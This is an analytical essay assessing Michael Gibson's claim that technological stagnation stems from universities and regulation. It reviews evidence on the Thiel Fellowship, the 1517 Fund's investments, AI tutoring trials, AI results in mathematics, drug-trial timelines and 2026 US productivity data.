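His main argument is neater than any of his individual cases. Suppose Smil is right that mature technologies improve by only 1 or 2 percent a year. Then progress is fragile, and a society shouldn't put needless obstacles in its way. The physical and social theories are therefore compatible, and "Stagnation is a choice". The first part of this is persuasive, but the argument doesn't fully support the slogan. If physics limits most fields to slow improvement, removing the obstacles might raise the rate from 1 percent to 2, which would be well worth having but would not restore the pace of progress from when cities first got electric light.

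*Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, an economist's essay in Knowledge Problem, agrees with Askonas that the main limits are social, but doubts that there is any stagnation. It points out that natural gas overtook coal in American electricity at the fast end of the range Smil had forecast. Its best argument against Smil is that nobody can learn whether a burst of innovation like that of 1867–1914 could happen again without trying for one.

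Even if Askonas were completely right, that would support Thiel more than Gibson, because Gibson's essay mostly blames regulators, activists and the mass media. At one point he does ask whether anyone has overturned a major scientific paradigm since governments began funding research on a modern scale. Geologists did in the 1960s, when they accepted plate tectonics.

### Were universities to blame?

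Jeffrey Folks, who reviewed *Paper Belt on Fire* for the *University Bookman*, thinks many people would agree that innovation has slowed since about 1970, but he finds the claim that universities are largely responsible "difficult to accept or to prove". As a test, he notes that college enrolment fell by about 10 percent over a decade, which on Gibson's logic should have produced a burst of invention, and he sees no evidence of one. This isn't a very good test, because students who stay away because of fees or a pandemic are mostly not would-be inventors, and any inventions might take decades to show up in national output. But Folks is right that the book never supplies a better test.

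The timing of the slowdown gives Gibson's diagnosis little support. After the Second World War, Vannevar Bush, who had run America's wartime research, argued successfully that universities were the best place for basic science. According to American Affairs, the states then founded 189 regional universities between 1946 and 1975. Productivity growth was fastest from 1960 to 1973, in the middle of this expansion, and fell to nothing in the eight years after 1973. If institutions had hardened slowly, growth should have declined slowly too. Productivity growth also revived from 1997 to 2005, without a matching recovery and decline in universities. Gibson can attribute the revival to computing, but the sudden drop in 1973, the year of the first oil shock, is harder for him to explain.

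Gibson could reply that the damage came with a delay. Greer gives him some support, noting that the great inventions on Smil's list came before modern academic science, so the university may be what went wrong. That is too generous to Gibson, since two items on the list, electromagnetic waves and synthetic ammonia, owe a great deal to Heinrich Hertz and Fritz Haber, who were both professors at Karlsruhe when they did the work. A delay of 25 years would also fit almost any postwar change, including television and motorways. American Affairs also raises the possibility that growth would have been even slower without the money spent on universities and research.

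A weaker version of Gibson's claim would be easier to defend. If ideas take more effort to find every decade, a scientist's time is worth more than it used to be, and a system in which the typical researcher waits until 42 for a first major grant wastes that time. This argument doesn't require anything to have changed suddenly in 1973, and it is compatible with Gordon, Bloom and Smil all being partly right. It would justify most of the reforms he wants, but not the claim that bad institutions explain most of the slowdown, or the hope that fixing them would restore the growth of the 1960s.

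### What the fellowship and the fund can prove

Gibson's other evidence is what his young people went on to do. Scott Alexander could find no complete list of Thiel Fellows, so in Astral Codex Ten he estimated that there had been 200 to 250, based on about twenty a year for about twelve years. He counted at least eight who had founded companies valued at more than $1 billion, or between 3 and 4 percent, which is a very high rate for any group of founders. One fellow, Dylan Field, co-founded the design-software company Figma, which listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2025.

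The programme's record shows that its early critics were wrong. Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, had called it the decade's "single most misdirected bit of philanthropy", and the journalist Vivek Wadhwa pronounced it a failure when the first fellows had not changed the world within about a year. Very able people plainly can build large companies without finishing college, and as Alexander says, Bill Gates had already shown this in 1975.

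It is much harder to show that the fellowship, or leaving college, caused the success. Suppose the programme picks 100 applicants and four of them build billion-dollar companies. If four of the next 100 on its list also do so after being rejected, the fellowship made no difference to the total. If none of them do, it may have caused all four successes. Alexander's count is consistent with both possibilities, because it covers only the fellows, whom Gibson and his colleagues chose for looking likely to succeed.

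A comparison group would fix only part of this, because a fellow gets $100,000, a famous backer, ambitious friends and two years out of college all at once. To find out whether leaving college helps, someone would have to give similar people the money and contacts and let them stay enrolled. Gibson now recommends a partial lottery for science grants, and a lottery among the fellowship's finalists would have produced better evidence for his views than any number of successful alumni.

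One critic, the New York University marketing professor Scott Galloway, said that ten smart recent Berkeley graduates he picked would outperform any ten dropouts from Gibson's fund in income or in founding companies. Gibson presents this as an example of the abuse he put up with, but Galloway was asking for a comparison, and the book doesn't provide one.

The 1517 Fund has a similar difficulty, with fewer cases. Its great success was Luminar, a company founded by a young dropout to make laser sensors for self-driving cars. Luminar went public at a valuation of about $3 billion, and Alexander puts the fund's gain at $200 million, though the fund seemed to have raised only about $25 million in all. Investors would have made about eight times their money on that one company. In venture capital, a single winner often pays for everything else, so a fund's total return is weak evidence of whether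 its method of choosing people is sound.

News reports in December 2025 said that Luminar had filed for bankruptcy. New companies often fail, and the bankruptcy doesn't erase any profit the fund made by selling earlier. It matters more for the stagnation thesis, because Luminar was the fund's best-known attempt at progress in physical technology. Its $3 billion valuation reflected investors' expectations of its sensors, and a fund can profit from such expectations even if they turn out to be wrong. Figma has lasted better, but it makes software, a field in which Gibson never thought progress had stopped.

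Alexander's main complaint is that none of this helps an average student. Thiel's programme turns down nearly everyone of ordinary talent, so even Thiel evidently doesn't think they should drop out and start companies. Alexander tries to extend the argument on Gibson's behalf by reasoning that founding a billion-dollar company is harder than being a budget analyst, so if founders can manage without degrees, analysts should be able to as well. He adds that America seemed about as dynamic in the early 1900s, when only 5 to 10 percent of people had been to college. But an analyst, unlike a founder, needs an employer to hire him.

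Gibson might fairly say that his argument was never about average students, because discovery depends on a small number of unusual people. That is a reasonable position for the stagnation thesis, but it supports only finding those people early and paying them to work. Most of his criticism of universities concerns the other students.

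## What does he expect from AI and other new technology?

Gibson hopes AI will get talented young people to the research frontier sooner. He said so in two 2025 interviews but discussed the subject for only a few minutes in each, so his view of AI is much less developed than his view of stagnation. His hopes for technology in general are older and appear in the companies he backs and in the last chapter of *Paper Belt on Fire*, which surveys the problems he most wants solved.

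### Eight fields and a fund

Gibson's list of unsolved problems covers eight fields, from energy to human flourishing. He also names teams already working on them, which according to Econlib range from obscure start-ups to project groups in leading corporations. Nobody could ever finish solving human flourishing, but most of the others have plain physical tests, such as whether a fusion plant delivers power at a price people will pay.

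The 1517 Fund has invested in most of these fields. Its transport investment was Luminar. In The Sure Shot Entrepreneur's *Some Ideas Can’t Wait. Accelerate Now*, Gibson and Strachman mention Rainmaker, which seeds clouds to produce rain; a company in Atlanta that edits plant genes; and a founder who began work on a better wound dressing after caring for her grandfather.

Its energy investment is Marathon Fusion, which works on the infrastructure that fusion plants would need. Strachman told Jim O'Shaughnessy that the company advertised internships at several universities and got little response until a professor warned his class that the work would be brutal, after which many students applied. The founders had expected to need people with PhDs, but they hired some of the interns full-time and did well with them. The story shows that a fusion company can manage without finished doctorates,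 but this one still relied on universities, because the interns were graduate students.

Gibson thinks his lack of expertise helps him. He told The Sure Shot Entrepreneur that prestigious experts slow progress because they are committed to particular theories and won't back a 22-year-old with a different idea for fusion, whereas he and Strachman "have no horse in this race". That could help them find a good idea that specialists have dismissed, but it doesn't help them judge whether an idea is good. They still rely on experts as advisers, without letting them veto a project. Strachman says they often introduce a founder to someone who knows the field and watch how the two get on.

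Something Ventured's *1517 Fund* (2025) names Luminar, Lambda and Positron as standout investments by the fund. Lambda started as a photo-sharing app and now rents out the chips that AI companies use, while Positron makes chips for running AI models after training. Gibson therefore stands to profit from the AI boom, yet he has been fairly restrained about the technology.

### What he has said about AI

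In the first interview, with O'Shaughnessy, Gibson said that AI, "as a tutor, as a tool", was already getting young people to the frontier of a field much faster than before. He said they were tackling hard problems in hardware and materials once out of their reach. He linked this to his prediction that people would one day prove their knowledge without a university.

He was more cautious in the second interview, published on 13 October 2025. According to Something Ventured's *Transcript of 1517 Fund with Danielle Strachman and Michael Gibson*, he again praised how fast self-taught people could now move. But he borrowed Balaji Srinivasan's phrase that AI works "middle to middle, not end to end". He said that in both writing and code, a person has to start the job, AI may carry it from the first quarter to the end of the third, and a person has to check and edit the result. He also thought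 AI might be plateauing, though it could take off again.

He was less sure about credentials, too. When the host suggested that people need some kind of credential, Gibson said that employers and investors struggle to tell real ability from a "lemon", and that he didn't know how to solve this. AI may make the problem worse. A portfolio of code used to be decent evidence that an applicant could program, but now an employer can't easily tell whether the applicant or an AI wrote it. Supervised examinations, which universities already run, could become more valuable.

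Gibson compared humanity to a skier with an avalanche behind him. The avalanche is death by asteroid, by climate or by stagnation, which might lead to wars over limited resources. The skier will die if he stops, but also if he goes too fast to avoid the rocks. Gibson concluded that the best rate of progress is somewhere in between, and complained that people on each side of the argument notice only one of the dangers. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that delay is safe, but Gibson didn't offer a way to tell whether AI is currently moving too fast or too slowly, and the comparison doesn't provide one. He did not say in either interview how governments should regulate AI.

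Gibson has not set out his hope for AI as a formal argument, but it depends on AI speeding up learning, people who learn faster making more discoveries, and those discoveries reaching the public.

His evidence so far is the young people he meets, and they could be impressive for other reasons. Strachman mentioned one to O'Shaughnessy, which is that today's teenagers can copy founders who are still in their thirties. She also recalled the first camp the fund ran for 14- to 18-year-olds, in what she called the very early AI days. The campers asked such advanced questions that she wanted them on the calls where the fund vets companies. If they were already that good when AI tutoring had barely begun, the fund's skill at finding such people probably explains more than the software does.

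### Do AI tutors speed up learning?

Results from controlled trials are mixed, and they depend a good deal on how the tool works. The most encouraging result comes from *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), a study of 194 students in a Harvard physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class built around discussion and problem-solving. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. But the instructors had designed the tutor carefully and supplied it with worked solutions, and they tested the students straight afterwards.

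*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how students perform after they lose access to AI. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 percent. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent worse than those who had practised without AI, probably because they had used it to get answers. Those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

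Adults can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete a task with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without, and they weren't significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

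This last pattern fits Gibson's argument quite well, because he is talking about autodidacts, who learn out of curiosity and are presumably the most likely to ask for explanations. All three trials, though, tested material that somebody already understood. A tutor with worked solutions can take a student through a physics course, but no worked solutions exist at the research frontier.

Core Memory's *A Young Man Used AI to Build A Nuclear Fusor* describes the sort of case Gibson has in mind. In August 2024 its writer came across a 20-year-old who had built a fusor at home, largely from mail-order parts. A fusor uses an electric field to drive atomic nuclei together, and it consumes far more energy than it releases. Building one at 20 is impressive, though Taylor Wilson, who later became a Thiel Fellow, did it at 14, in 2008, without AI. AI may well let many more people build fusors, but they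 would still be reproducing a design from the 1960s.

### Does an earlier start produce more discoveries?

The best case for Gibson here comes from Benjamin Jones, even though Jones's explanation of late starts competes with his. If scientists start late because they have more to learn, a tool that shortens the learning would address the cause, whether or not universities waste their students' time. Sinatra and her colleagues' finding also supports Gibson, though less obviously. If any paper in a scientist's career is equally likely to be the best one, a career that starts five years earlier contains more papers and so more chances of a great one.

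Chris Olah, a former Thiel Fellow, shows that the route exists. He joined the programme as a researcher interested in 3D printing, taught himself machine learning, and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, without having a degree. He did this years before AI tutors were useful, so his career is better evidence of what a grant and free time can do than of what AI can do.

Discoverers need equipment as well as knowledge. A 20-year-old who has learned materials science from a chatbot still has no furnace or microscope, and the usual grants will not pay for them until he or she is middle-aged. This hardly matters in software, where a laptop is enough. But in the physical fields on Gibson's list, AI tutoring would mostly increase the number of able people waiting for a laboratory, unless the grant reforms he wants also happened or private investors paid for the equipment.

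Adding people may not be enough either. In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication, Thiel said that about 100 times as many people earn PhDs now as in the 1920s. He reasoned that even if science were advancing as fast as it did then, the average scientist would be 99 percent less productive. The calculation is rough, since some researchers in the 1920s had no PhD, but it is consistent with the view of Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the same pace takes ever more researchers.

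### Can AI have the new ideas itself?

If AI can make discoveries, it matters less how quickly a young person reaches the frontier. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a December post on the forum LessWrong, Binder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

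AI did more than search for counterexamples, which made up about a fifth of its results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A single counterexample can refute a conjecture, and a computer might find one by trying enough cases, while a proof has to cover every case. The apparent plateau Gibson saw in 2025 did not last.

These results are awkward for his view that creativity is a separate faculty from intelligence. He could say that the creative part of mathematics is thinking of the question, and that AI only answered questions people had already asked. This would fit "middle to middle", since mathematicians supplied the problems at one end. But it would also mean that Andrew Wiles did nothing creative when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which Fermat had written down more than 350 years earlier. And it would make creativity nearly irrelevant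 to Gibson's own list, where the hard part is finding the answer. "We know what needs to be done," he told O'Shaughnessy. "We need to cure cancer."

He would do better to admit that AI has some of what he means by creativity. He would have to change little else in his views, because he has always said that nobody understands where new ideas come from. He called the subject a mystery when he spoke to Frontlines in 2023. If it is a mystery, he has no strong grounds for thinking that only people can have new ideas.

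Mathematics is also about the easiest field for AI to make discoveries that count. Software can check a formal proof, so even the last quarter of the work, which Gibson reserved for people, no longer always needs them. A theorem also needs no factory, patients or planning permission, unlike advances in any of his eight fields.

### The wait after the idea

The drug rentosertib shows how long physical testing can take after a drug is discovered with AI. Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find it, hopes it will treat a disease that scars the lungs. The company took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug, which it announced in 2021. It dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last and largest kind before approval, on 9 September 2026, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial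 of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well, which would bring the total testing time to more than eight years.

Suppose a drug takes twelve years, four to find and eight to test and approve. If AI cuts the search to one year, the total falls by a quarter, to nine years. Even if AI made the search instantaneous, the total would still be eight years. AI could help more by picking better candidates, since most drugs that enter trials fail. Patients would then get more new drugs from the same number of trials, though each drug would take as long as before.

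Some of those eight years are unavoidable. Lung scarring worsens over months, so doctors have to follow patients for a long time to tell whether a drug is slowing it. But the economist Eli Dourado thinks much of the burden is avoidable. His *Heretical Thoughts on AI* cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 per patient to $500,000, and attributes most of it to dysfunction in the industry. He thinks AI's biggest contribution to medicine would be to make it cheaper to get drugs to market. Similarly, he expects digital tools to help somewhat in energy, but not with the main obstacles. Computers, the internet and mobile phones didn't remove the worst bottlenecks in such industries, which he thinks is why the wider economy stagnated while information technology advanced quickly.

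*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation*, a 2025 reply to Thiel, argues that the line between bits and atoms is too sharp, because digital tools already change physical industries such as logistics, farming and drug discovery. Rentosertib supports this only for the first stage of drug development, and when anybody can take the drug depends on the later stages.

Thiel puts even more weight on those stages. He told The Harvard Salient that, in his experience investing in nuclear and biotech companies, there are a decent number of good ideas, but getting them past regulators is "wickedly tricky". If a reactor takes 15 years to build instead of two, he said, that suggests the trouble isn't only in the universities. If he is right, more ideas from AI would mostly add to the number waiting for approval. Gibson has also criticized regulators, telling Frontlines that the Food and Drug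 Administration at first wouldn't let people test for COVID. But in the two 2025 interviews he didn't explain how AI, or the young people it trains, would get past such agencies.

### What the 2026 growth figures can show

The American economy has grown quickly during the AI boom. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that output rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, or about 1.1 percent within the third quarter itself. An upward revision to the figure reflected consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out had fuelled.

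This investment is a reason to interpret fast growth cautiously. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output straight away, whether or not the computers inside ever make anyone more productive. Growth can therefore be fast because investors expect a great deal from AI, even before there is evidence that they are right.

Output per hour is a better guide, and its growth looks more ordinary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) reports a 2.1 percent rise in the third quarter from a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is above the 1.4 percent average of 2005–18 but well below the 3.0 percent of 1960–73.

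Even this figure combines gains from new methods with gains from new equipment. Nobody can separate the two yet, because the Bureau will not publish total factor productivity for 2026 until 2027. One year's number would be weak evidence anyway, since it moves with the business cycle. It also would not show whether the gains came from energy, transport and medicine or, once again, mainly from computing.

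Weak figures would not prove that AI had failed, either. Factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and a drug discovered in 2026 may not reach patients until the mid-2030s.

In 2025 Thiel expected less from AI than many people in his industry did. The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (December 2025) quotes him in its headline. That June, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI was more than nothing and less than a total transformation of society. He compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps one percentage point a year to growth for ten or fifteen years, and he wasn't sure AI would be enough to end the stagnation.

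An extra point a year for that long would make the economy 10 to 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. That would be a lot of money, but the country had a similar boost from 1997 to 2005, and it faded. In 1999, two years into that boom, no one could have predicted from the productivity figures that it would fade.
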